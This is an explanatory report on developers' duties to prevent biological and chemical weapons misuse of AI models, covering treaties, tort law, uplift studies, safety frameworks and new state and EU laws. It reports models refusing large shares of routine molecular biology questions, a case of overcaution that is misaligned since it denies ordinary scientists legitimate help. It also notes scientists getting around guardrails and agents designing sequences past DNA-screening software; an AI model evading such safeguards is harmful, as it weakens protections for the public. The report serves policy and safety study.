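# Developers' duties to prevent biological and chemical misuse of AI models, and independent testing of their guardrails

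## Why developers are being asked to prevent weapons misuse

Artificial intelligence (AI) models can help a chemist plan a reaction or a biologist design a protein, and they might also help someone make a weapon. Since 2023 governments have been asking the companies that train the most capable models to prevent this. The companies have accepted some duties voluntarily, California, New York and the European Union have written others into law, and legislators and researchers have proposed more. These duties fall on the developer, the organisation that trains a model, rather than on the businesses that build products on it or the people who use it. Most of these duties involve finding out whether a model could give dangerous help and maintaining guardrails. A guardrail (many documents say "safeguard") is any measure by the developer that stops or hinders harmful use, such as training the model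 to refuse certain requests or checking who its customers are.

The matter became pressing in 2025. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis of research by more than 100 experts, reports that several companies added guardrails to new models that year because pre-release tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Failing to rule out this risk is a weaker finding than showing that the models would give such help, and much of the argument over developers' duties is about how much to require on evidence of that kind.

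### General-purpose models and biological design tools

The Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan explains in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that a model is a mathematical function that maps inputs to outputs. A narrow model is trained on data about one kind of task, such as steering a car or diagnosing a disease. A general-purpose model is first trained on an enormous body of data, including much of the text on the internet, and its developer then refines it with further training. It can write software, answer questions about chemistry and, increasingly, carry out multi-step plans on a computer. ChatGPT and Claude run on general-purpose models. The heaviest duties usually fall on developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, which laws often define by the computing power used to train them.

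A biological design tool is a specialised AI model trained on biological data. Some tools predict a protein's shape from its sequence, and others propose new proteins or stretches of DNA. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026), a review, reports that one of these tools, Evo 2, was trained on about nine trillion DNA base pairs. The distinction between biological design tools and general-purpose models is becoming less clear, because a general-purpose model can now operate specialist software for a user. The same review reports that Claude autonomously designed new protein binders, molecules that attach to a chosen target, and that laboratory experiments confirmed them.

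How a developer releases a model matters as much as what the model can do. A developer that keeps the model on its own servers receives every request and can refuse or investigate it. With an open-weight model, anyone can download, run and alter the trained parameters, and the developer cannot recall them. Many biological design tools are open-weight.

Biology and chemistry have no clear line between helpful and harmful knowledge. During the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers used protein models to predict which variants of the virus would thrive and which would escape immunity, and this sped up work on vaccines and treatments. Forecasts of immune escape help vaccine designers prepare, but they would also interest someone who wanted a virus that vaccines do not stop. Drug designers likewise need to predict toxicity to avoid it. Chan and colleagues describe how researchers reversed that aim in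 a drug-discovery model, which then listed tens of thousands of candidate toxic molecules within hours. Turning such a list into a weapon would take much more work. Still, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the chemical weapons treaty, drew a similar conclusion in its expert report *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), that tools for speeding up legitimate chemistry could also reduce the expertise and time needed to design a toxic chemical. A developer could make a model safe by leaving virology and toxicology out of its training, but the model would then be much less useful to doctors and drug companies.

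### Whom existing law binds

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, was the first treaty to ban an entire category of weapons of mass destruction. SIPRI's *Biological weapons and health security threats* counts 190 member states. *Biological Weapons Convention*, from the UN disarmament office (UNODA), summarises the main articles, under which members undertake never to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire such weapons, or to help anyone else acquire them. The treaty binds only states directly. It reaches people and companies through the national laws that Article IV requires each member to have, prohibiting the same conduct on its own territory.

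The Biological Weapons Convention has no institutional structure and no formal arrangements for verifying that its members comply, according to CBW Events, a service that reports on the treaty's meetings. CBW Events also points out that biological weapons have not spread as many commentators feared. In 2022 the members ended a 21-year deadlock and put verification back on the agenda. The working group they set up for this has its last five working days in December 2026. The Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference warned in August that without agreement the process "risks imploding", as CBW Events recorded in *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026).

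The Chemical Weapons Convention is much stronger on this point. Its members accept a verification regime for listed toxic chemicals and their ingredients. Any member that doubts another's compliance can also request a "challenge inspection", a surprise visit that the other state has no right to refuse. According to OPCW's overview, *Chemical Weapons Convention*, states must enforce the ban on persons "natural or legal" within their jurisdiction, which includes companies. But the inspectors check chemicals and the plants that make them. The policy researcher Javaid Iqbal Sofi (2026) observes in *The World Has Arms Control Regimes, But AI Companies Are Not Answering* that the OPCW, despite having 193 member states, cannot compel a private AI company to submit its test results or consult the organisation before releasing a model.

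Congress implemented the biological treaty in U.S. criminal law through the *Biological Weapons Anti-Terrorism Act of 1989*, which became law in May 1990. The Act sets a maximum sentence of life in prison for anyone who "knowingly develops, produces, stockpiles", acquires or possesses a biological agent or toxin for use as a weapon, or who knowingly helps a foreign state or an organisation to do so. The ban excludes protective and other peaceful purposes. The U.S. Code's later version, *Prohibitions with respect to biological weapons* (2013), also covers attempts, threats and conspiracies, and makes it a separate offence to possess an agent of a type or in a quantity that no peaceful purpose justifies. Congress widened the law in this direction after the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people.

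Both versions require a physical agent or a guilty mind, and usually both. A developer whose model explains something to a stranger holds no pathogen and ordinarily knows nothing of the stranger's plans. The drafters of the two treaties and the 1989 Act were thinking of governments, terrorists and laboratories, not of the makers of tools that give advice.

Tort law, an older body of law that lets injured people sue for compensation, does apply to developers. It requires everyone to take reasonable care not to harm people whom their activities foreseeably endanger. Ramakrishnan finds that this ordinary negligence rule is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers today. How it applies to a weapon that somebody else built is unsettled. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) expect many courts to ask whether the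 developer could have foreseen the misuse, and the companies' own public warnings make this hard to deny. But some courts have shielded gun manufacturers from liability even for foreseeable misuse, on grounds of public policy, and American states could split over AI in the same way.

### The arguments for and against a developer's duty

The case for giving developers this duty is that they know their models best and control access to them. A developer chooses the training data, can run thousands of trial questions, and sees patterns of use that no single customer sees. Van der Merwe and colleagues expect regulators to lag well behind the companies in information and technical skill, and Ramakrishnan writes that society is, largely unavoidably, relying on frontier developers to discover and reduce the risks of their own products. Developers also decide when to release a model, to whom and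 with which guardrails. They can give trusted researchers access before the public, as Anthropic and OpenAI have both done with powerful models.

Another reason to require precautions before release is that criminal and tort law act late for a harm on the scale of an epidemic. Criminal law mostly applies to people who have already obtained a biological or chemical agent or tried to, and tort law applies only after an injury. Damages also deter such harms poorly because a company cannot pay out more than it has, as van der Merwe and colleagues note of catastrophes in general.

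Some developers take precautions voluntarily, but competition is the usual reason given for making the duty a legal one. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a commitment to pause development if it could not show adequate safety measures in time. According to Sofi, the company reasoned that such promises do not work when competitors make no equivalent ones. If a company that wants to be careful says this about its own promises, the case for a rule that also binds its rivals is fairly strong.

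Opponents of a duty point out that somebody else commits the crime. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a novice learns to break into a crypto wallet, and he finds it implausible that the developer should be liable just for releasing it. Courts have long been wary of imposing such duties, and have ruled, for example, that car dealers need not find out whether their customers hold a driving licence. The law professor Ryan Calo told Axios for *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability, meaning liability without fault, on AI makers if they regard AI as socially useful. *Chemical & Biological Weapons and Artificial Intelligence* (Chaudhry and Klein, 2024), a Future of Life Institute brief, calls for strict liability for systems that facilitate biological or chemical attacks, arguing that profit-driven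 developers otherwise have little reason to spend money on precautions.

The objection is a good argument against holding developers liable for whatever their users do, but a weaker one against requiring them to take particular precautions. Banks, for example, must check who their customers are, even though the money launderer is the wrongdoer.

Another objection is that much of the knowledge is already public, in textbooks, journals and search results. The relevant measure is therefore uplift, which is how much more a person can do with a model than with other available resources. Early controlled studies found little uplift over ordinary internet access. Chan and colleagues conclude that the gains so far are mainly in computer-based work, and that hands-on laboratory skill is still a substantial barrier. The Congressional Research Service, in *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues*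 (2026), adds that someone must still physically make and test an AI-generated design to find out whether it works.

On this view, the better place for a duty is the point where a design becomes a substance. A White House policy of 5 November 2026 follows that logic by requiring recipients of federal life-science funding to buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers that check both orders and customers. This places the burden on suppliers and buyers, not necessarily on AI developers. In June 2026, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft AI also asked Congress for mandatory screening by companies that sell DNA and RNA, warning that the knowledge barriers to biological weapons might "meaningfully erode" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *AI CEOs from OpenAI, Anthropic, and Microsoft set aside their rivalry*). Anthropic proposed legal duties for frontier developers in the same month. Screening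 and developers' duties can coexist, and both would be needed to cover biological and chemical weapons, since checking DNA orders does nothing about chemicals.

### From pledges to statutes, 2023 to 2026

The first steps were voluntary. In 2023 leading developers promised the White House that they would test their models for dangers including ways to "lower barriers to entry for weapons development, design, acquisition, or use". That October, President Biden's executive order on AI called for evaluations of whether AI could make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats easier to develop. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish safety frameworks, which are a developer's written rules for finding, judging and reducing catastrophic risks from its models. A typical framework sets capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that require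 specified guardrails. President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025, but companies continued to use frameworks, and Bengio and colleagues count twelve that published or updated one that year. Legislators then began to turn the practice into law. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both from 2025, require frontier developers to have safety frameworks and report incidents, though New York's law doesn't take effect until 2027. The European Union's AI Act contains related rules. Congress has considered bills on AI and weapons threats and on DNA screening, but as of November 2026 it had not enacted a law giving any agency broad authority over AI, according to the Congressional Research Service.

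### Duty, test and enforcement

Any rule against weapons misuse has to settle what the developer must do (the duty), how to check whether it has done so (the test), and what happens if it has not (the enforcement). A rule can contain one of these without the others. The biological treaty imposes a duty on states but provides no regular test. The chemical treaty has a duty, inspections and an article on sanctions. The Seoul commitments described duties in some detail but set no penalty for breaking them.

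A developer's duty may be as light as publishing a safety framework or as demanding as maintaining guardrails that withstand a determined attack. Sofi criticizes existing laws for requiring little more than a published framework. He thinks the risk calls for developers to disclose their weapons-related test results to outside bodies with real authority.

There are two kinds of test. A capability evaluation measures what a model could do for a user without guardrails. A guardrail test measures how well the guardrails work when someone tries to misuse the model. A very capable model with sound guardrails may be safer to offer than a weaker one with none. Developers or a government institute can run both kinds of test. Several proposals would also involve an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private or non-profit body that a government licenses or designates to assess AI developers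 or systems.

The main dispute over enforcement is whether punishment or cooperation should come first. Punitive enforcement relies on fines, lawsuits or bans once someone finds a breach. Cooperative enforcement first seeks disclosure and repair, and reserves penalties for developers that conceal problems or refuse to fix them. It may include a safe harbour, which gives developers legal protection if they meet stated conditions, such as submitting to tests and fixing any problems found.

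How these duties are enforced affects what tests can reveal. Ramakrishnan defends negligence liability but warns that the prospect of lawsuits discourages developers from investigating and disclosing the risks they are best placed to find. He would keep the liability and also empower government institutions or neutral outside experts to make sure developers look for those risks.

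## The evidence that AI models raise the risk

How strict a duty should be depends on how much a model helps someone who wants a weapon. Researchers study this by comparing models' scores on written tests with those of human experts, running controlled trials in which novices work with or without a model, and asking experts to judge models' output. Models now score higher than specialists on most of the written tests, and in some trials they have helped novices a great deal with written tasks. But the largest laboratory trial did not show that they help novices complete a complex procedure.

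### Written tests

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which the biosecurity group SecureBio published in 2025, covers practical problems in virology laboratories. Each question lists four to ten statements, and an answer scores only if it includes all the correct ones and no others. Chan and colleagues report that virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, while the best model of the time scored 43.8%. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that this model outscored 94% of the virologists. The virologists had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could use any resource except AI models and colleagues.

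Open-weight models now pass this level too. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives November 2026 results on four SecureBio tests for thirteen of them, including the company's own Beam.

| Test | What it covers | Questions | Experts | Beam | Best of the thirteen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCT (text-only part) | Troubleshooting in virology | 107 | 21.1% | 52% | 56.4% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Laboratory work with human pathogens | 100 | 31% | 61% | 61% |
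| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Routine laboratory knowledge | 200 | 33% | 48.5% | 59.3% |
| World-Class Biology | Research problems that need rare expertise | 96 | 14% | 37.9% | 47.9% |

The experts' figure for the VCT is their actual score. For the other tests, it is a mark that SecureBio describes as above the typical expert's, so the comparison slightly favours the humans. Each test has only 100 or 200 questions, so a model's score could easily be off by seven to ten percentage points. An error of that size makes the ranking of the models unreliable, but it is far smaller than the gap between the models and the experts. Reflection AI warns, though, that such scores do not establish whether a model can complete a laboratory procedure or make its user better at one.

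The evidence is less clear on questions closer to weapons. In 2025 Anthropic gave its model Claude Opus 4 a set of 33 questions about biological weapons, written by staff at the consultancy Deloitte. The model beat experts with relevant PhDs on 17 of them, one fewer than its predecessor and well below the 27 that Anthropic had set as its level of concern. Anthropic gave this result little weight either, because the human graders' marks varied a lot.

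Other tests give a model software tools and a task. Chan and colleagues report that every AI agent they tested on SecureBio's ABC-Bench beat the median expert at designing DNA fragments, getting sequences past the software that screens DNA orders, and programming laboratory robots. In three laboratory checks, a robot that followed a model's code assembled the DNA correctly. The screening results are harder to interpret. In Reflection AI's run of the screening task, the best open-weight model averaged 46.2%, but the task had only ten sequences, other AI models graded the answers, and nobody ordered any DNA to see whether a supplier would accept it.

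### The Bio Capabilities Index

SecureBio combines the results of its tests into a single score, the Bio Capabilities Index. The tests range from laboratory troubleshooting to writing code for laboratory machines. The index uses the same method as the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general measure from the research group Epoch AI. The method estimates the difficulty of each test and the ability of each model together, which puts all the models on one scale. SecureBio launched the index in June 2026 with a public dashboard that covers nine companies' models over more than three years.

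Models' scores on the index are clearly trending upward, according to SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*. Some newer models score below older ones from the same family because their developers have added guardrails that make them refuse risky biology questions, and the index counts a refusal against the model. SecureBio finds that frontier models are still improving on the questions they do answer.

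While testing one pre-release model, SecureBio found that Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 refused between 35% and 90% of the questions on human pathogens and molecular biology, yet scored higher than the new model on the questions they answered. A regulator who relied on the plain index could mistake refusals for a lack of ability, but anyone who got past the guardrails would have access to the model's full ability. Leaving out refusals doesn't fully solve this problem, since each model is then scored on a different set of questions.

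The molecular biology test covers routine laboratory knowledge, so a model that refuses a large share of its questions is also failing to answer questions that ordinary biologists ask.

### Trials on paper and at a computer

A controlled trial measures uplift more directly than a test does, because it compares people who have a model with similar people who have only the internet. Two such studies from 2024 found little difference. The research institute RAND randomly assigned 15 teams to plan a biological attack with or without a model. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the plans did not differ significantly in viability (p = 0.64; chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 64% of the time). OpenAI's study of 100 people found at most a mild, statistically insignificant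 advantage from GPT-4, according to Chan and colleagues. Both studies are now mainly of historical interest, because they used models from 2023 and trials with later models have had different results.

One of those later trials informed Anthropic's 2025 decision to release Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), the control group used only the internet, while others also had a Claude model without its guardrails. Deloitte graded the plans. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) reports that people with the Claude 4 models, especially Opus 4, scored much higher and made far fewer critical mistakes. Gupta and colleagues list scores of 2.53 times the control group's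 for Opus 4 and 1.70 times for Sonnet 4, a less capable model. Because the groups were so small, either figure could be fairly inaccurate.

Anthropic was one of the companies that added guardrails because they could not rule out that a model would help novices, and it called the step precautionary. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute looked for human uplift trials at seven AI companies and listed none for the six other than Anthropic.

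Zhang and colleagues tested 57 novices on eight sets of biology tasks, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people without a science background worked through the written tests, alternating between the internet alone and the internet plus several leading models. The other 47 had science backgrounds and could program, and most of them did a single computer task under only one of these conditions. With models, novices' accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%. Their odds of answering correctly were 4.16 times as high, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of values that fits the data) from 2.63 to 6.87.

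Access to a model raised the novices' VCT score from 5.1% to 27.7%, above the experts' 22.2%. Novices with a model beat experts on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison. The models often scored even higher working alone, so the novices were not using them to their full potential. One long virology task showed no gain, perhaps because Zhang and colleagues had given everyone the key scientific paper, which left less for a model to find. The evidence that models help novices with computer tasks is fairly strong, although the results on the written tests come from only ten people, who knew when they had a model.

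Gupta and colleagues, most of them at Amazon, ran a much larger trial and got a more reassuring result. They recruited 527 people with limited training in the relevant science and asked them to plan a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack from a set scenario. About 140 worked on biology and about the same number on chemistry. Some had only the internet, some had a pre-release model from the start, and others planned without the model one day and revised with it the next. Experts graded the plans without knowing which ones involved the model.

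The trial counted uplift as material only if it was statistically significant, came to at least 10% of the grading scale, and appeared both in plans people wrote with the model and in plans they revised with it. Only the radiological plans met this standard, and Amazon added guardrails and retested the model before wider release. The biology plans showed no material uplift, which is good evidence that this one model did not greatly improve novices' biology plans. It doesn't refute Anthropic's result, because the models differed and the trial's standard could miss a real but modest gain.

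### The laboratory trial

Making a weapon also takes manual skill, which a written plan can't demonstrate. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial of this kind, which ran from June to August 2025. The trial randomly assigned 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters switched off. Over 39 four-hour sessions, without a teacher, the participants attempted five tasks that together stand in for producing a virus from its genetic sequence.

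The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with access to models did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore consistent with models making success much less likely or more than doubling its likelihood.

The interval is this wide because almost everybody failed. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. After the trial, they pooled all five tasks and estimated that a model makes success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with models also got further at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. These later analyses suggest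 a modest benefit and make a very large one unlikely, at least for novices using models from mid-2025.

Models often gave participants wrong DNA sequences or recommended the wrong materials, and novices would find such errors hard to notice, which helps to explain the result. Both groups also rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which makes sense for skills that people learn by watching. In other ways the trial was easier than a real attempt. Hong and colleagues provided a fully equipped laboratory and an inventory that held the right materials, so participants didn't have to acquire anything secretly.

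In an earlier pilot, in 2024, Anthropic had eight people carry out basic laboratory procedures. It found no uplift from using a model, but everyone did surprisingly well, with or without one. Anthropic took this as a sign that tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people rarely write down, might be less of a barrier than many believe. Hong and colleagues' low completion rates count against that view for complex procedures, though their novices also did better than expected at growing cells, a skill that people traditionally learn from a mentor.

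### What experts conclude

Experts who question a model at length can notice dangers and mistakes that a test score doesn't show, but they usually have no control group. According to passages of Anthropic's report quoted by The Stack, a technology news site, specialists who probed Claude Opus 4 for the company saw substantially more risk at some stages of developing a weapon, but also critical errors that would have stopped many people from succeeding. Another expert spent two days with the model and thought it unlikely to give much worrying help to people who were already experts.

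In an analysis cited by Chan and colleagues, some researchers argue that assessments finding little uplift understate the risk, that tacit knowledge is less of a barrier than people suppose, and that frontier models can accurately guide a user through recovering a live virus from commercially made DNA. But a novice may not be able to follow accurate guidance successfully, and so far only trials like Hong and colleagues' have tested whether novices can.

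In August 2026 RAND published a threat assessment that proposes nine measures against AI-enabled biological attacks. Owens reports in *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) that the assessment's lead author, Steph Guerra, said AI's abilities in biology were advancing very fast but that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed", which leaves open the possibility that some have.

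Later assessments do not overturn this judgement. Writing in September, Chan and colleagues knew of no published study in which AI had designed a new human pathogen and a laboratory had confirmed that it worked. Reflection AI, which had an interest in the result, rated Beam's effect on biological and chemical weapons risk as limited. Evidence from use is scarce. The Congressional Research Service notes that in September 2026 Anthropic reported that working scientists had got around its biological guardrails, but the company did not claim that they meant harm.

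### The thin evidence on chemical weapons

Nearly all of this evidence is about biology. SecureBio's tests and index do not cover chemical weapons, and neither do the trials by RAND, OpenAI, Anthropic, Zhang and colleagues, or Hong and colleagues. Gupta and colleagues' study is a rare exception, but it covers only planning.

The experts judged the model's instruction to be at expert level in 69% of the study's chemical cases, against 19% of the biological ones. On average, they gave model-assisted chemical plans an 11% chance of causing mass casualties, compared with 2.6% for biological plans. Yet the chemical plans were technically no better than those of people with only the internet, perhaps because the internet already supplies much of the same help. When people revised their plans with the model, only the practical side, such as avoiding detection, improved, and that gain fell short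 of the study's threshold. Almost nobody has run a trial on chemical weapons, so a single rule for both kinds of weapon would extend findings about biology to chemistry.

### Acting before the evidence is complete

Sceptics think the physical work of making weapons keeps them rare. The newsletter Hyperdimensional argued in early 2024 that a weapon takes specialised equipment, know-how and a lot of experimentation, and that anyone who has all of these probably doesn't need a chatbot. It also doubted that a model trained on internet text could add much to what is already on the internet. The argument about physical work has held up much better than this second one, which later trials have weakened. In Zhang and colleagues' study, novices with models did far better than novices who could search the web.

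Others doubt the tests. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Ho and Berg (2025) asked whether companies' evaluations show that a model could help an amateur build a weapon. Hong and colleagues suggest that they might not, because experts write the questions in technical language, whereas a novice may not know what to ask or when an answer is wrong. AI-generated designs may also fail. Chan and colleagues point out that a new DNA sequence is not automatically dangerous, because a pathogen capable of mass harm would probably also need to spread, cause severe disease and evade immunity.

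Those who want a duty now reply that governments cannot wait for proof. SecureBio expects uplift to increase gradually, with no single moment at which a model becomes dangerous, and fears that governments will improvise after a shock if they wait. Anthropic describes the danger as low in probability but very high in impact, and adds that cheaper DNA synthesis and standard laboratory kits are already lowering the material barriers. Zhang and colleagues want governments and developers to either show that a model does not make dangerous biology meaningfully easier or strengthen its guardrails before wide release.

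This reply is persuasive largely because laboratory trials are slow compared with model releases. Hong and colleagues finished their trial in August 2025 and published it in February 2026, and two new models came out during the eight-week trial itself. If a rule required laboratory evidence first, that evidence would be about models that people had already stopped using.

The evidence makes a good case for requiring developers to test each new frontier model and to keep guardrails ready for the most dangerous requests. It gives much less support to rules that would bar models from helping with whole areas of biology. Not every precaution is worth its drawbacks, as models' refusals of routine biology questions show.

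## What developers have promised and what the law requires

Developers have responded to this uncertainty with their own plans, called safety frameworks. The laws of California, New York and Illinois mostly require a company to have such a plan, publish it and follow it, and they let the company judge whether the plan is good enough. The European rules require somewhat more.

### How a safety framework works

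A company begins with a threat model, an account of how someone could use its AI to cause a catastrophe. It derives its capability thresholds from that account, such as the ability to guide a novice through making a known biological weapon. If evaluations indicate that a new model has reached a threshold, the company must have the matching guardrails in place before release, and it should withhold the model if the guardrails do not reduce the risk enough.

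METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced this kind of policy in 2023. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the frameworks that twelve companies had in place in December 2025. All twelve describe guardrails for released models, but only nine set capability thresholds, and only nine give conditions for holding back a release.

Deciding whether a model has reached a threshold takes judgement. Under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, OpenAI first runs tests that it can repeat cheaply on many models, and it sets beforehand the scores that might indicate that a model has reached the threshold. A low score can help to rule out a dangerous ability, but a high score does not prove that the model has it, so OpenAI also considers other evidence, such as experts' attempts to draw out harmful help and more expensive tests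 by outside groups. It treats a single round of testing as a lower bound on the model's ability, because better prompting or software tools might bring out more later. When OpenAI could not rule out that a model had reached a threshold, it has treated the model as having done so.

### The thresholds of three companies

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. Version 3.4 took effect in July, and Anthropic still listed it as the latest in December. A model reaches the lower threshold if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a potentially catastrophic weapon and use it. It reaches the higher threshold if it can replace the scarce experts whom a team would otherwise need to develop a new kind of weapon. Anthropic has in mind perhaps a few hundred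 such experts worldwide, a team with millions of dollars and some recent PhDs, and a weapon that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19.

At the lower threshold, Anthropic promises to maintain guardrails, including classifiers (programs that screen requests and answers) and limits on who can use the model without classifiers. It also promises to keep looking for ways around its guardrails and to protect the model from theft. At the higher threshold, it promises to apply protections at least as strong to a wider range of uses.

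OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability levels, High and Critical. A model is High if it meaningfully helps novices create known biological or chemical threats. It is Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the engineering or synthesis of a biological threat through connected equipment without human intervention. A High model needs adequate guardrails before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development. The *Frontier Governance Framework* repeats these definitions almost word for word as its Tier 2 and Tier 3.

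Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, which METR quotes, has a single level for misuse involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model reaches this level if it gives people with low to medium resources enough uplift to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale". Expected harm depends on what the model can teach people, how many would try an attack, and how much damage they would do. Google DeepMind therefore has to estimate more than OpenAI or Anthropic does, although its definition is closer to what the public cares about.

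The companies also measure uplift against different baselines. OpenAI compares a model with the tools available in 2021, while Google DeepMind compares it with a world without generative AI. Anthropic's higher threshold uses the best AI models of 2023 as its baseline. A fixed baseline prevents a company from comparing each model only with its slightly weaker predecessor and finding little uplift every time.

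All three definitions are vague about quantity. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique on an online forum, points out that OpenAI's High level could mean enabling 0.01% of novices or all of them. Anthropic's "significantly help" has the same problem. Even a large, precise laboratory trial would not show whether a model had crossed such a threshold, because the companies have not said what success rate would count.

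Chemical weapons get less attention than the wording suggests. OpenAI says it prioritizes biological evaluations because biological threats could be more severe. This may help explain why the evidence on chemical uplift is so limited.

### Who decides, and who can change the rules

Each company judges its own models. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final decision. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company. The board and the trust must approve the decision if it relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models already pose similar risks. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leaders accept or reject them, and a committee of the board oversees the process.

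Outsiders have a small guaranteed role. Anthropic requires an external review of its risk report only when a model could automate AI research and the company has also removed important information from the public version. Crossing a biological or chemical threshold does not by itself trigger a review, though the trust can ask for one at other times.

The companies can also rewrite their frameworks. Anthropic has published nine versions of its own since September 2023. In 2024 it found that it had finished a set of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline, and it extended the interval to six months, saying this would avoid rushed, lower-quality tests. That argument is reasonable, but the change also shows how easily a company can relax a rule it has just broken. Anthropic has also changed its higher biological threshold, which until 2026 concerned help to moderately resourced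 state weapons programmes. It replaced that threshold in 2026 and revised the replacement in May.

Competition has influenced these changes. In April 2025 OpenAI added that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without similar protections, according to the news report *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025). In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development for a related reason. However, GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic kept its existing biological and chemical guardrails among the promises that do not depend on competitors. Anthropic's promise on these guardrails is now firmer than OpenAI's.

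OpenAI's thresholds may soon change as well. In August, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was revising the *Preparedness Framework* after its model Astra came close to the Critical level for cyberattacks. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was the first of the company's models to reach that level. That finding concerned software vulnerabilities, not biology or chemistry.

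### From promises to law

The new laws build on these company frameworks. *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the think tank CSIS, compares nine laws, bills and voluntary schemes up to June 2026, including the four below. It finds that all nine would have developers write a safety framework, publish at least part of it, assess their models' risks and take measures to reduce them.

| Rule | Whom it covers | Outside assessment | Start and status |
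|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue, for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Optional, but the developer must disclose whether it used one | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | The same as in California | The same as in California | Governor signed it in December 2025; takes effect in 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Developers of frontier models, and their outside evaluators | Mandatory | Approval came by June 2026 |
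| EU Code of Practice, safety and security chapter | Companies that sign it, for models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations and others that the EU's AI Office designates | Mandatory, with two exceptions | Voluntary; enforcement of the AI Act behind it due from August 2026 |

The operations in the table are the individual calculations a computer performs during training. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that only three models exceeded 10²⁶ operations, two from xAI and one from OpenAI, and that about fifteen more fell between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. These estimates may miss some models, since Anthropic, which made none of the three, also prepares separate documents to comply with SB 53. Still, the European threshold is ten times lower and clearly covers more models.

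Computing power is a poor guide to biological danger, because a specialised biology model could be dangerous and still fall far below either limit. When California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a stricter predecessor of SB 53, in September 2024, he warned that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the large ones the bill covered, or more dangerous. The EU can designate a smaller general-purpose model as posing systemic risk. A draft of SB 53 would have let California's attorney general propose ways to deal with smaller developers, but legislators removed that provision.

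SB 53 requires a large developer to write, publish and follow a framework that explains, among other things, how it sets and assesses its capability thresholds. New York and Illinois also require a published framework. California and the EU require reports on individual models. A company that signs the EU Code must define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that its model has not reached. The company therefore has to decide what it would regard as more dangerous before it builds such a model. METR (2025) has published a sample framework based mainly on the Code, with sections on how a company decides that a risk is acceptable and when it expects to reach higher risk levels.

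**How the rules name biological and chemical risk.** All four rules list biological and chemical weapons together with radiological and nuclear ones. The three state laws define a catastrophe by its size. According to OpenAI's summary, California's definition requires a model to contribute materially to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. An attack like the anthrax letters of 2001 would not meet the death threshold. The EU's definition of a serious incident includes a single death, so its reporting duty covers much smaller attacks.

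**When developers must report incidents.** California and Illinois usually give developers 15 days to report an incident, and New York gives them 72 hours. All three shorten the deadline to 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent threat of death or serious injury. The EU Code allows two to 15 days, depending on the harm.

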